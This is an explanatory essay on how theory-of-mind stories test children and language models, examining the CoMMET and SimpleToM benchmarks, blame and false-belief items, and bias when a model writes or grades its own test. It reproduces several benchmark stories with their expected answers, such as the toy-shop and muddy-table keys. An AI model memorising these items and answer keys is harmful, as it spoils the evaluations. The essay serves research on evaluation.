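# Fairness, lying and guilt in children's stories as a test of social reasoning in AI models

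## Why a story can show whether someone separates belief from truth

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, knowledge and feelings to others and use them to explain or predict what they do. Psychologists usually measure it in children by telling a short story, with pictures or dolls, and asking what one of the characters thinks or will do next. More recently, researchers have given such stories to AI models, mostly language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it). Some of the questions are moral, such as whether a character deserves blame, whether someone lied, or how a person feels after an unkind remark. *CoMMET* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 591 such stories, patterned on a test that MIT psychologists wrote for children aged 3 to 12.

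A tester who writes a story decides what is true in it and what each character sees, and so can give a character a belief that the listener knows is false. If the listener then answers according to the character's belief, that is some evidence that the listener is reasoning about the character's mind. The strength of this evidence depends on how else the listener could have reached the same answer, and there are more ways to do so than one might expect.

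### The chocolate in the basket

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees attribute mental states to others. They called this ability a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict behaviour. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, primatologists answered no and put the question aside for a time. But it led child psychologists to ask when children acquire a theory of mind.

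Correctly predicting what another individual will do does not show that the predictor has considered that individual's beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and other commentators on the chimpanzee paper recognized this, and *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains it with an example. Suppose a child knows that the chocolate is in the basket, watches Sally hunting for food, and expects her to look in the basket. The prediction is correct, but it required no thought about Sally's mind because the chocolate really is there. When a character's belief is true, "where does she think it is?" and "where is it?" have the same answer, so a child who can answer only the second question will also get the first right.

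The story therefore has to give its character a false belief. Wimmer and Perner published a test of this kind in 1983, and PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry reprints their abstract. Children aged 3 to 9 watched two sketches in which a character put an object in one place and left. While he was away, the object was moved to a second place, and the children had to point to where he would look when he came back. None of the 3- to 4-year-olds pointed to the right place both times, compared with 57% of the 4- to 6-year-olds and 86% of the 6- to 9-year-olds. The zero is striking because children who were guessing would sometimes have been right both times. Forgetting does not explain much of the failure either, since 4- to 6-year-olds who went wrong had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases.

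In the next part of the sketches, the character, still mistaken about where the object was, wanted either to tell a friend where to find it or to mislead a rival. To mislead the rival, he would point away from where he believed the object was, which in this story meant pointing to where it actually was. Children who had answered the first question correctly also got this one right 85% of the time, having him send the rival to the true location and the friend to the empty one. This question is hard to answer correctly by assuming that deceiving someone means saying something false.

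The best-known version is a simpler one that Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith made in 1985 to use with autistic children. Sally puts her chocolate in a basket and goes out, Anne moves it to a box, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look. Four-year-olds tend to say the basket, and younger children tend to say the box.

Stories can also involve second-order beliefs, which are beliefs about what another person believes. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Leo asks his mother for a red race car, then shouts across a noisy shop that he wants the blue robot instead. She doesn't hear him. The race cars are sold out, so she buys a robot to console him and tells him the shop had none of the toy he asked for. Leo is sad, then opens the bag and is astonished to find the robot. His mother falsely believes he still wants the race car, and Leo falsely believes she knows he wants the robot. His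 surprise makes little sense without that second false belief. *John thinks that Mary thinks that…* (Perner and Wimmer, 1985) studied beliefs of this form in children aged 5 to 10. Children usually master them about two years after they can deal with the Sally and Anne story.

### Two requirements for a valid test

By 2020 psychologists had dozens of tests that supposedly measured theory of mind. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) reviewed the classic ones and concluded that most can be passed without representing another person's mental state, and some without representing any mental state. They set two requirements for such tests, which people who build tests for AI models have since adopted.

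The first requirement, called "non-merging", is that the test must force the respondent to keep the other person's mental state separate from the respondent's own. *FANToM* (2023), a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) built from conversations, gives the example of an object on a sofa. If the respondent also thinks the object is on the sofa, the answer "she believes it is on the sofa" could describe either her belief or the respondent's. This is a more general form of the true-belief problem.

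*FANToM* offers a workable account of what "the respondent's own" belief could mean for a machine. It treats a model that receives the entire conversation as an all-knowing observer, which must keep the character's view separate from everything else in the text. When a language model reads about Sally, its input includes the sentence saying that the chocolate is now in the box, but it still has to answer "basket".

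The second requirement, "mentalizing", is that no simpler process should be able to explain success. The name is confusing because many psychologists use it for theory of mind as a whole. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) complain that the field's terminology is inconsistent and propose a shared set of concepts. *SimpleToM* (2024), another benchmark for language models, gives associative learning as an example of a simpler process. *FANToM* warns that a model can find the right answer by matching patterns if that answer shares many words with a prominent part of the story. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) repeats both requirements for the newer models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

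According to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, Quesque and Rossetti judged that false-belief stories meet both requirements, as do the Strange Stories, a set of short tales about people who say things they do not literally mean. The popular Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, in which people choose a word for the expression in a photographed pair of eyes, does not meet both, because people can pass it just by recognising an expression and labelling it.

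That verdict seems a little generous on the second requirement, at least when the respondent is a machine, because it could answer "basket" without considering Sally's beliefs. It could always name the first place the story mentions. It could also reason that Sally did not see the move, so she does not know where the chocolate is and will get it wrong. With only two places to choose from, the wrong one is the basket. This reasoning uses what Sally saw but never gives her a belief about where the chocolate is. Fabricius, Gonzales and colleagues (2021) argue in *Perceptual Access Reasoning (PAR) in Developing a Representational Theory of Mind* that young children go through a stage of thinking like this, and part of their monograph deals with tasks that have three options. Adding a third, empty location helps because "she'll get it wrong" no longer picks out a single place, while "she thinks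 it's in the basket" still does.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) adds another route, which is general knowledge. Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen, and Sally moves it to the bedroom while Anne is away. A model may say that Anne will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. All of these routes produce the expected answer in the tester's key without using what the character believes. They can be called "answer-matching".

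### What failure and success are worth

Bloom and German wanted psychologists to stop using the false-belief task as *the* test of theory of mind, mostly because they thought failing it was weak evidence that a child lacks one. A child who hears about Sally has to follow two characters, work out that Sally could not have seen the switch, remember both locations, and understand that the question is where she *will* look, not where she *should*. The child also has to override the nearly always reliable rule that people go and get what they want.

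Zaitchik tested how much of children's difficulty with the false-belief task had to do with minds. In her version, as The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes it, Sally takes a Polaroid of the ball in its first location. Anne then moves the ball, and the experimenter asks where the ball will be in the picture. The photograph is out of date, as Sally's belief is in the original task, but nobody has a false belief. Three-year-olds fail this too, and Bloom and German infer that their trouble with the original task may be general. Older autistic children pass the photograph task but fail the belief task, which points to a specific problem with beliefs.

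Bloom and German held that success, unlike failure, is informative, and that a two-year-old or a chimpanzee who passed would be big news. This argument does not carry over to language models. Unlike a two-year-old, a language model has very probably read hundreds of retellings of Sally and Anne, with the right answer attached and usually explained.

One test of self-recognition puts a red dot on an animal's forehead and sets the animal in front of a mirror, to see whether it touches its own head. Hu and colleagues point out that an engineer could program a robot to raise an arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass, but that would not show that it recognises itself, or that the test is useless for animals. Hu and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers disagree about theory of mind in language models partly because some ask whether a model gives the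 answers people give, while others ask whether it reaches them by the same kind of computation. They think evaluations should address the second question. That standard is demanding, since psychologists also disagree about how people understand others' mental states (by applying a theory, by imagining themselves in the other's place, or by reading mental states fairly directly off behaviour). To judge a story test, we can use a weaker standard and ask whether the model's answer depends on what the character believes, without settling whether that dependence works as it does in people.

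### How blame and lying came in

How we judge someone's action often depends on what they knew. A girl who eats a snack she finds on a desk has made a mistake if she thought it was hers, but has stolen it if she knew it was her classmate's. The classmate loses the snack either way. Similarly, someone who says something false but believes it is mistaken, not lying. Conversely, a true statement can be meant to deceive, as when Wimmer and Perner's character told his rival the truth while trying to mislead him.

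To answer a question about blame or lying, the listener therefore has to work out what the character believed and then use that to judge what the character did. A listener who considers only the harm, or only whether the words were true, will misjudge a character who was mistaken about what would happen or what was true.

Lies were part of the method from the start. In another of Wimmer and Perner's experiments, children heard about two characters with conflicting goals, one of whom said something that served their own goal. To recognise the statement as a lie, the children had to infer the plan behind it. Four- to five-year-olds correctly judged it a lie 28% of the time, and five- to six-year-olds 94% of the time. This improvement comes at roughly the age when children begin to pass the false-belief questions.

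### The booklet task

CoMMET derives from a test that combines these ideas. *Open dataset of theory of mind reasoning in early to middle childhood* (Sotomayor-Enriquez, Gweon and colleagues, 2023) describes the test and releases the answers of 321 children aged 3 to 12, of whom 68 are autistic. The sessions took place at MIT between 2009 and 2017. An experimenter told a story from memory over about twenty minutes, turning the pages of a binder of illustrations and handing the child magnetic figures to place on the page. A camera recorded the session, and a researcher marked the answers afterwards.

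In one version of the story, Diana puts her snack in a drawer at class snack time, and someone moves it to the desk while she is away. The experimenter asks the child where Diana will look. There are only two places to choose from, so a child could guess correctly by chance. Whatever the child answers, the experimenter then shows Diana looking in the drawer and asks why she looks there. The child can't answer this question by picking one of two places at random, but scoring it requires deciding which explanations count as correct.

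The easier of the other items require the child to grasp that two people can want different things. Harder ones involve false beliefs, blame and mistaken reference. Chen and colleagues explain mistaken reference with a parallel example: a child asks Grandpa for the big apple, but leaves hide the biggest one from him, and he picks the medium apple because it is the biggest he can see. To predict his choice, the listener has to know what "big" means from where he stands.

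There are two booklets. The team wrote the second so that it could test the same children again later, and added harder material.

| | Booklet 1 | Booklet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 258, aged 5–12 | 127, aged 3–12 |
| Questions | 41 | 65 |
| Two-way choices | 25 | 27 |
| "Why" questions | 14 | 25 |
| Control questions | 2 | 13 |
| Blame | yes | yes |
| Lies, sarcasm, second-order beliefs | no | yes |
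| Cronbach's α | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| McDonald's ω | 0.94 | 0.96 |

(Sixty-four children did both, which is why the columns add up to more than 321. Three- and four-year-olds got a shortened Booklet 2 of 50 questions, without the hardest ones.)

The two figures at the bottom measure reliability, which is roughly how far children who do well on some items also do well on the others. Both are high, given a maximum of 1. Sotomayor-Enriquez and colleagues take them to suggest a common factor behind the items, which is reasonable, but the figures cannot show what that factor is. Older children do better at nearly everything, so in a sample that runs from kindergarten to the edge of adolescence, anything that grows with age will make scores on the items correlate. However, scores on the "why" questions still correlated with scores on separate two-way choices after the researchers controlled for age,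 which counts in the task's favour.

Language ability is a more specific possible explanation. Abel, Thye and colleagues (2026), in *Neural and behavioural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in five-year-old children*, gave a 46-question version of the task to five-year-olds in Edinburgh. The 58 children born at term answered 62% correctly and the 52 born very early answered 49%. Differences in how well the children understood spoken language explained most of that gap. This complicates using the task on language models, because understanding language is what they do best, and part of what makes the task hard for a five-year-old may hardly affect them.

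### What the children's scores show

In *Development of the social brain from age three to twelve years* (2018), Richardson, Lisandrelli and colleagues gave 122 children 24 questions that had counterparts in both booklets. Scores rose strongly with age (rank correlation 0.66). In the part of this data that Abel and colleagues reused, 27 three- and four-year-olds averaged 57% and 30 five-year-olds averaged 72%.

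Richardson and colleagues used six of the 24 questions, all standard false-belief questions, to sort the 65 children under six. Thirty children passed, with five or six correct, fifteen failed, with two or fewer, and twenty landed in between. That middle group is large, because a child who suddenly understood that beliefs can be false should go straight from failing to passing. On the rest of the test, the children who passed averaged 75%, the middle group 57% and those who failed 55%. Sotomayor-Enriquez and colleagues regard 50% as a conservative figure for guessing, since explanations are hard to guess, so even the children who failed probably understood something about desires and feelings. They were also about a year younger than those who passed, and worse at a card-sorting game that requires dropping one rule for another. This fits Bloom and German's suspicion that part of the difficulty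 lies outside theory of mind.

The same children had watched a short animated film in a brain scanner. The regions that adults use to think about other minds already worked as a distinct network in three-year-olds, and the network matured gradually after that. Richardson and colleagues found no abrupt change in the network when children start to pass false-belief questions. They call their analyses exploratory, and they interpret passing as one step in a longer development, in which children later learn to judge degrees of blame and understand sarcasm.

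The most useful figures for fairness and lying would be the children's scores on the blame and lie items at each age, but neither paper reports them. Richardson and colleagues include blame in the total score, and Sotomayor-Enriquez and colleagues describe their spreadsheets without reporting accuracy for each concept. The spreadsheets do have a row for every child's answer to every item, with the concept and a 1 or 0 for correctness, so anyone can calculate the scores. The label "hard" on these items also needs to be checked against this data, because the researchers took it from earlier studies and did not test it on their own 321 children.

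## How the multi-turn stories are built and told to a model

Chen and colleagues began CoMMET by turning the booklet task into 39 stories in a format they call a StoryTurn. The format divides a story into turns, each with five fields: a piece of story text, feedback on the previous answer, a question, an image and the expected answer. The model gets everything except the expected answer and replies in its own words before the next turn. Some fields can be empty. The first turn has no feedback because there is no earlier answer, and a later turn may have no new story text because one piece of story often leads to several questions.

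Thirty-nine stories make a small test, so Chen and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro, a Google language model, write more. For each new story, they showed it one existing story as an example. A related model drew the pictures, and people checked the results. The finished benchmark has 591 stories and 1,976 questions.

The 591 stories are not independent tests, because there are about fifteen for every original, and a story written from a single example is likely to keep much of its plot. A new version might replace the robot with a kite and the mother with an uncle, but the uncle would still fail to hear. A model's shortcut or blind spot on one version will probably carry over to the others. The large number of stories therefore gives a precise measure of how well a model handles these plots, but is weaker evidence of how it would handle a new one.

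People revised about 567 of the 844 images, and Chen and colleagues sorted these by their main fault. The most common was stray text (243 images), followed by people or objects in the wrong place (137), details that contradicted the story (77), people or objects that appeared twice (66) and clues to the answer (44). Some of these faults would have spoiled the test. In one picture, a mother apologises for not having bought the right toy while the toy sits in plain view of the child. Duplicates can also cause problems, because a picture that shows a character in both the old place and the new one makes it unclear who could have seen what.

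The text of 399 stories contains everything the model needs, while the other 192 also depend on a picture. Sorting them takes some judgement, and an earlier version of the paper put 463 stories in the first group. Failures on stories that need the picture are hard to interpret, because the model may just have misread the picture. In one such story, the model has to say where the duck with sunglasses is in a row of rubber ducks. Finding the answer, which is the middle, takes careful looking but hardly any thought about Leo, the boy who wants the duck.

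Chen and colleagues also label each task with the mental states it involves. The labels come from ATOMS, a classification psychologists drew up while reviewing theory of mind tests for young children. It lists seven: beliefs, desires, emotions, intentions, knowledge, percepts (what someone sees or hears) and non-literal communication, such as sarcasm. CoMMET adds moral reasoning, which ATOMS does not cover. A task can have more than one label. The toy-shop story, for example, is labelled as both belief and desire.

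A question's label describes its topic, but a model may not need to reason about that topic to answer correctly. In the desire stories, the model is told which of two objects a child prefers and then asked which one the child will choose. Almost every model gets these right, including small ones, but a model could do so by repeating the object from the previous sentence.

### When a contestant writes the test

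A Gemini model judges the answers, and Gemini models are among those tested. This could bias the scores in their favour, and two experiments in other fields give some idea of how much.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model gains from taking a test it wrote. Seven models wrote questions and answer keys in mathematics and language understanding, and every model took every test. Because some tests were easier than others, Yuan and colleagues divided each model's score by the average score on that test, then compared this ratio with the model's ratio on a test written by people. On their own tests, models gained an average of 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language understanding, where 1 is the average model's score. Most of the gain (67% and 80%) came from wrong answer keys. A model that makes a mistake while writing the key tends to repeat it while taking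 the test and gets credit for it. Familiar topics and wording explained the rest.

The people who checked CoMMET's stories could correct a wrong answer key, which is fairly reassuring. Their checks help less with "why" questions, which often have several acceptable answers. If Gemini put one reason in the key, another Gemini model may be more likely to give that reason than an equally good one.

A model that writes a test gains a larger advantage if it also scores the answers. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in languages such as Bemba and Aymara, for which little training text exists. All three models then translated the texts into English. When an independent program scored the translations, writing the texts moved a model up by 0.09 to 0.24 places on average in a ranking of three. When the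 writer also did the scoring, it moved up by 0.26 to 0.55 places, and every model ranked itself first. This advantage should be smaller for stories in English, because models write more varied text in languages they know well, but Xu and colleagues also found the effect in open-ended chat.

People wrote the original booklet stories, so they offer a rough check on whether Gemini does well on CoMMET because a Gemini model wrote the stories there. If it does, it should perform noticeably worse against its rivals on the booklet stories. With pictures, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered every question correctly in 26 of the 28 stories whose text was complete, compared with 23 for GPT-5.4 and 20 for Claude Opus 4.7. Without pictures, the figures were 26, 25 and 22. On the 11 stories that needed the picture, Gemini answered every question correctly in 8, and the other two models in 5 each. There are few stories,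 but the results suggest that any lead Gemini has on CoMMET does not come mainly from a Gemini model having written them. They don't rule out the possibility that the judge model is lenient towards models from its own family.

### The toy-shop story, turn by turn

The story about Leo, his mother and the robot has five questions, which require very different amounts of reasoning about minds. To say which toy his mother thinks he wants, the model has to notice that she never heard him switch from the race car to the robot. This is an ordinary false-belief question, but a model could also answer it correctly by naming the toy in the only request she heard, without considering what she believes.

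The middle of the story is easier. Leo is sad when his mother tells him that the shop had none of the toy he asked for, as almost any child would be, whichever toy he has in mind. The fourth question is about what she actually bought, and it only requires remembering the story. One of the eight adult volunteers who answered part of the benchmark still got it wrong, because they were not sure whether she had bought a robot or nothing.

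Then Leo opens the bag, and the model has to explain why he is surprised. Leo thinks his mother heard him ask for the robot. So when she says the shop had none of the toy he asked for, he thinks she means robots, although she means race cars. He therefore doesn't expect to find a robot in the bag.

Most of the errors Chen and colleagues found in this story were on this last question. The most common wrong answer was that Leo believed his mother did not know he had changed his mind. GPT-5.2 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash, all from late 2025, made this mistake. His mother indeed didn't know, but only the reader can see that. The models attributed the reader's knowledge to Leo, which is the confusion that Quesque and Rossetti's "non-merging" requirement is meant to expose.

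The mistake is easy to make because the story still makes sense with it. If Leo realised that his mother hadn't heard him, he would think she meant race cars, expect some other toy, and be surprised that she happened to choose the one he wanted. He is surprised either way, so the ending doesn't reveal the mistake. Asking which toy Leo thinks the shop had run out of would separate the two readings. The answer is the robot if he thinks she heard him, and the race car if he thinks she didn't.

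A correct answer to the last question is limited evidence that a model understood Leo's beliefs. Chen and colleagues accept an answer if it says that Leo did not expect the robot and doesn't claim that he knew his mother hadn't heard. "He didn't expect to get the robot" would pass, but a model could infer that from the word "surprised" and the contents of the bag, without working out what Leo thought his mother had heard. Failure on this question is more informative than success, because the typical wrong answer shows quite specifically what the model got wrong about Leo. Bloom and German held the opposite view of the false-belief task, where they considered success more informative.

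### What the feedback gives away

CoMMET's feedback often lets a listener who has answered wrongly follow the rest of the story, as the booklet experimenter does by showing Diana at the drawer. The feedback also changes what the next question tests.

One story in the booklet works like the one about Grandpa and the apples. Marie asks her father for "the big cookie", but he can see only the small and medium ones from where he stands. Most models, including Gemini 3.0 Pro and GPT-5.2 Chat, predicted that he would pack the large one. Chen and colleagues then told them that he packed the medium cookie, and asked why. The models replied that the large one might be too big for a snack. This is a sensible guess about fathers in general, but it ignores what this father can see. Once a model has been told the outcome, it only has to give a plausible explanation, and there is usually more than one.

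Asking "why" can also expose a lucky guess. LLaMA 4 Maverick, a model from Meta, correctly predicted the medium cookie, but its explanation cited an instruction from Marie's mother to take the one in the middle, which she never gave. It would have looked better than Gemini on the prediction alone.

Some turns state the character's belief outright. In the "diverse belief" stories, a child is looking for an object that may be in either of two places. The model guesses where it is, is told that the child believes it is not there, and has to say where the child will look. This set-up cleverly makes the child's belief differ from the model's guess without revealing where the object is. But the model doesn't have to work out the belief, and only needs to know that people look for an object where they believe it is.

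In the third turn of these stories, the child searches and finds nothing, and the model has to say where the object really is. Models often named a third place or answered that the location was unknown. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models do not robustly distinguish reality from belief. That seems too strong, because someone who had never thought about the child's belief could answer correctly by elimination (if it isn't here, it must be there). "Unknown" is even defensible if the story only suggests that the object *may* be in one of the two places.

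To test whether feedback helps, Chen and colleagues counted how often a model got the next question right after answering one wrongly and receiving feedback. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, they compared the feedback written for each story with a control message that read only "Your answer is wrong."

| GPT-4o's next answer was correct | Story feedback | "Your answer is wrong" |
|---|---|---|
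| Text complete, pictures included | 6 of 7 | 6 of 8 |
| Picture needed | 17 of 37 | 23 of 36 |

The first row contains too few errors for a firm conclusion, and strong models also made too few errors on these stories to give a reliable rate. In the second row, the bare statement did at least as well as feedback that told the model what had happened. How much better is unclear, because elsewhere in the paper Chen and colleagues give GPT-4o's result with story feedback as 12 of 37 rather than 17. The difference between the two kinds of feedback could easily be due to chance if the correct figure is 17, but would be hard to explain by chance if it is 12.

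One of their examples suggests why a bare "wrong" might help. In a story about a father buying a hat, the feedback was "Oh look, Dad is actually buying the striped hat." Asked to explain this, GPT-4o said that perhaps he liked it better. In the control, where it read only that its answer was wrong, it gave the expected answer, that the striped hat was next to the mirror. Chen and colleagues think that the control sometimes made the model attend more closely to the story. GPT-4o may not have treated "Oh look" as a correction.

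These counts do not measure whether a model can correct a mistake, because it never gets a second try at the question it missed. A correct answer to the next question may only mean that question was easier. Studies of learning from feedback usually have the model try the same problem again, so they must hide the solution. *Feedback Friction* (2025) used three kinds of feedback, from "The answer is wrong!" to comments by a stronger model, all designed not to reveal the answer. CoMMET can reveal the answer because the story then continues with a different question.

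Feedback may contribute little to a model's improvement, even when the solution stays hidden. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) tested whether a "student" model corrected more wrong answers after comments from a "teacher" model than by simply trying again. Repeated attempts explained a large share of the improvement, although the best teachers added something. CoMMET would need a similar comparison, in which the model goes on to the next question without feedback, to show how many of GPT-4o's 17 (or 12) correct answers were due to the feedback.

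### What telling the story in turns adds

If a tester tells the whole story and then asks all the questions together, some questions give away the answers to others. "Why does Diana look in the drawer?" reveals where Diana looked. In one CoMMET story, the model has to say whether a girl called Mia feels sad or fine after her prize disappears, and the next question begins by stating that she feels sad. Asking the questions in separate turns avoids this problem, because the model answers each one before it reads the next. Telling the story in turns also lets a tester ask the model to predict what Marie's father will do before the story reveals it.

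When a story is told over several turns, a model's earlier answers stay in the conversation and may affect its later ones. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, found that performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task when the details were spread over several messages instead of given in one. Models often tried to answer before they had all the details, filled the gaps with assumptions and then failed to recover. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that removing the model's earlier replies restored part of the lost performance on mathematics problems. In some conversations, a detail the model had invented early on led to a wrong answer several turns later.

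This should affect CoMMET less, because most of its questions are answerable when the model reads them and feedback can correct an early mistake. But a reply like LLaMA's, which invented an instruction from Marie's mother, could still mislead a model later in a longer story. The model would then fail a question about someone's belief for a reason unrelated to beliefs. Testers could check for this by starting a new conversation for each question and including the story only up to that point, which would hide both later events and the model's own mistakes. Comparing these scores with the original ones would show how much the earlier conversation affects the model's answers.

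Chen and colleagues describe their format as more natural than asking everything at the end, and closer to how psychologists test children. The order of events and questions is much the same. But children in the MIT sessions handled the characters and could ask the experimenter to repeat or explain a question. They asked often enough that Sotomayor-Enriquez and colleagues gave these requests a column in their data. The model reads an almost entirely fixed script. Its answers may affect the feedback, but never what the characters do. It cannot ask Leo's mother what she heard or tell her about the robot, so the test does not show whether a model that can explain the misunderstanding would also try to prevent it.

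## Questions about fairness and blame

Adults deciding whether to blame someone usually consider both what the person did and what they meant to do. When the two differ, as in an accident, adults mostly go by what the person meant, but children take years to learn to judge this way.

### How children learn to excuse an accident

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget told children about two boys. One broke eight cups by accident, and the other broke one cup while trying to take some jam when his mother was away. Young children thought the first boy was naughtier. *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* (Gvozdic, Moutier and colleagues, 2016) reports that Piaget found children focus on outcomes until the age of eight or nine. *Exploring the Role of Theory of Mind in Moral Judgment* gives the age as six.

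The two boys differ in both the damage they did and what they were trying to do, so children's answers are hard to interpret. A child could understand that taking the jam was naughty and still think that breaking seven more cups was worse. Later researchers used pairs of stories that differed only in intention or only in outcome, and they explicitly described the character's state of mind. With these stories, even some three- to five-year-olds judged deliberate harm to be naughtier than accidental harm. But most of these studies also found that children relied more on intentions, and less on outcomes, by the age of seven to nine.

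Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) call this change the outcome-to-intent shift and say its cause is poorly understood. Piaget thought that children reorganise their moral concepts, a view that Lawrence Kohlberg later developed. The concepts may instead stay much the same while children get better at working out what others believe, or at holding back a first reaction.

Young children find accidents harder to judge than failed attempts to cause harm. Gvozdic and colleagues cite a study in which five-year-olds blamed people who tried and failed to hurt someone as readily as older children did, but children did not judge accidental harm leniently until they were about eight. Buon, Seara-Cardoso and Viding (2016) propose an explanation in *Why (and how) should we study the interplay between emotional arousal*. Suppose Mr Blue is swinging, doesn't see Mr Red coming up behind him, and knocks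 into him. An observer reacts to Mr Red's distress by thinking badly of whoever caused it, then realises that Mr Blue did not mean to, and has to suppress the first reaction. If Mr Blue aims at Mr Red and misses, nobody is hurt, so the observer has no such reaction to suppress.

This explanation relies on an emotional response to the victim, so it gives no direct reason to expect the same weakness in a language model. But a model could have the weakness because harm and blame often occur together in its training text.

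Killen and colleagues (2011) looked for a link between judging accidents and understanding false beliefs. They told children about a boy who meant well but did something harmful because of a false belief, then asked what he had intended and whether he should get in trouble. Children who did not understand false beliefs were more likely to think he had bad intentions and to want him punished. Children did not credit him with good intentions at high rates until seven or eight, well after most pass a standard false-belief task. So understanding false beliefs seems to help children judge accidents, but is apparently not enough.

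Even the link between understanding false beliefs and excusing accidents is open to doubt. Gvozdic and colleagues, like Bloom and German, point out that passing a false-belief task also takes general skills, including suppressing a tempting answer. If excusing an accident takes that skill too, children who are good at one will tend to be good at the other, whether or not they use beliefs to judge blame.

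Gvozdic and colleagues tested this idea with 72 children aged 5 to 8, recruited at a Paris science museum. The children judged wordless cartoons in which a character on a swing hits Mr Red on purpose, hits him by accident, or stops swinging just before Mr Red stumbles on his own. Training then directed one group's attention to what the characters intended. A second group had the same training plus a warning not to focus too much on the consequences, and a third had neither. When the children judged the cartoons again, only the second group gave more weight to a character's intention than to whether he had caused the harm.

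Gvozdic and colleagues excluded a further 29 children who did not complete the training successfully. The second group lost 15 of its 39 children, so its results come from the ones who coped best. This probably does not explain the whole effect, because the group that only learned about intentions lost 12 of 36 and did not improve in the same way. A bigger problem is that telling children not to focus on the consequences comes close to telling them the answer. The result shows that these children could take intentions into account when someone told them how. It is weaker evidence that they lacked self-control. The first study in *The Development of Moral Evaluations in Children and Adults* also found no relation between moral judgements and executive function, the group of skills that includes self-control.

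The wording of a question about blame also matters. In Cushman's account, as Buon and colleagues describe it, people judge whether an act was wrong by considering what the person had in mind, but decide on punishment mainly by considering who caused the harm. This predicts that children will start to say an accident wasn't wrong at a younger age than they start to say it shouldn't be punished. If so, two tests could give different results with the same children and the same story because one asks "was it naughty?" and the other asks "should he get in trouble?". Tests for AI models use other words, such as "fair" and "reasonable".

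### The muddy table

One of CoMMET's stories, labeled "moral reasoning based on false beliefs", is about an unfair accusation. Dad asks Mia to wipe the dining table, and she cleans it until it shines. While she is in the kitchen getting a drink, her brother Tom runs in with muddy shoes, climbs on the table and runs away. Mia comes back, and Dad walks in too, sees the footprints and gets mad at her for making a mess.

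The model has to answer three questions and explain each answer. Is it fair that Dad is mad at Mia? Is Dad mad at Tom? Is Mia mad at Tom? The characters know different things:

| | Did Mia make the mess? | Did Tom make the mess? |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Knows she didn't | Knows he did |
| Tom | Knows she didn't | Knows he did |
| Mia | Knows she didn't | Doesn't know |
| Dad | Wrongly believes she did | Doesn't know |

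Mia's position is the most interesting, because she knows that Dad is wrong without knowing what really happened.

The expected answer to the first question is that Dad's anger is unfair because it is not Mia's fault that Tom made the table dirty. A model can get this right just by noting that Tom did it. Dad's belief makes no difference, since his anger would be just as unfair if he had watched Tom climb on the table and blamed Mia anyway. Even a child who judged only by who caused the damage should find this question easy. In the cartoons, Mia would be like the character who stops swinging before Mr Red falls, not the one who hits him by accident.

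"Fair" is also ambiguous here. Dad is doing Mia an injustice, but he has made an honest mistake that many people would excuse. A model that judged Dad by what he believed might answer that his anger is fair from his point of view, which would disagree with the expected answer. So the first question rewards judging by the facts, although the story is supposed to be about false beliefs.

The second question is better. A model that ignores what Dad knows will probably answer that he is mad at Tom, because Tom made the mess. Chen and colleagues expect the model to explain that Dad isn't mad at Tom because he doesn't know Tom climbed on the table. But the model only has to mention Dad's ignorance, since none of the three expected explanations includes his false belief that Mia made the mess. The story also more or less states that belief when it gives the reason for his anger.

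Mia's case is similar, except that the expected answer is debatable. According to the answer key, she is not mad at Tom because she didn't see him make the mess and so doesn't know who did. But she knows that she didn't make it, Dad obviously doesn't think he did, and she has a brother. A model that answered "probably, because she would guess it was Tom" would be marked wrong, even though that answer requires more reasoning about Mia's point of view than the expected one.

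All three expected answers begin with "No", so a model that always said "no" would get every yes-or-no part right, and only its explanations could show that it hadn't understood the story. The explanation for the first question helps little, because the expected reason, "because Tom did it", requires no thought about anyone's mind. The test therefore relies on the explanations for the other two questions to distinguish a model that keeps track of who knows what from one that doesn't. Adding a version of the story in which Dad sees Tom on the table would help, because the answer to the second question would become "yes".

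### Mary and the mouldy crisps

A model that misjudges a character may have failed to work out what the character knew, or may have worked it out and not used it. *SimpleToM* separates these possibilities by asking three questions about each story. In one story, Mary picks up a can of crisps in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The crisps inside are mouldy. The first question is whether Mary is likely to know about the mould. The second is whether she will pay for the crisps or report the mould. The third states that she paid and asks whether that was reasonable. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing should score about 50%.

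The first question tests explicit theory of mind, the ability to say what a character knows or believes. The other two test applied theory of mind, the ability to use that to predict or judge what the character does. The distinction comes from research on autistic children and others who can sometimes say what a person believes without using it. Moran (2011) found a similar pattern in moral judgement. Non-autistic participants judged accidental harm to be less wrong than attempted harm, but autistic participants did not reliably distinguish the two, because they gave too little weight to the person's innocent intention.

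The *SimpleToM* team had four language models write 3,600 two-sentence stories. These cover ten kinds of situation in which someone would naturally miss something important, such as a hidden fault in a second-hand fridge or cheating in an exam on another floor. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "notices", so a model has to use general knowledge, such as that people can't see into a closed can, to infer what a character knows. Three people checked each story, and the team kept the 1,147 in which none of the three found a problem.

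The team then tested 21 models. These are the percentages of correct answers for some of them:

| | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5 | 7.6 | 29.1 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
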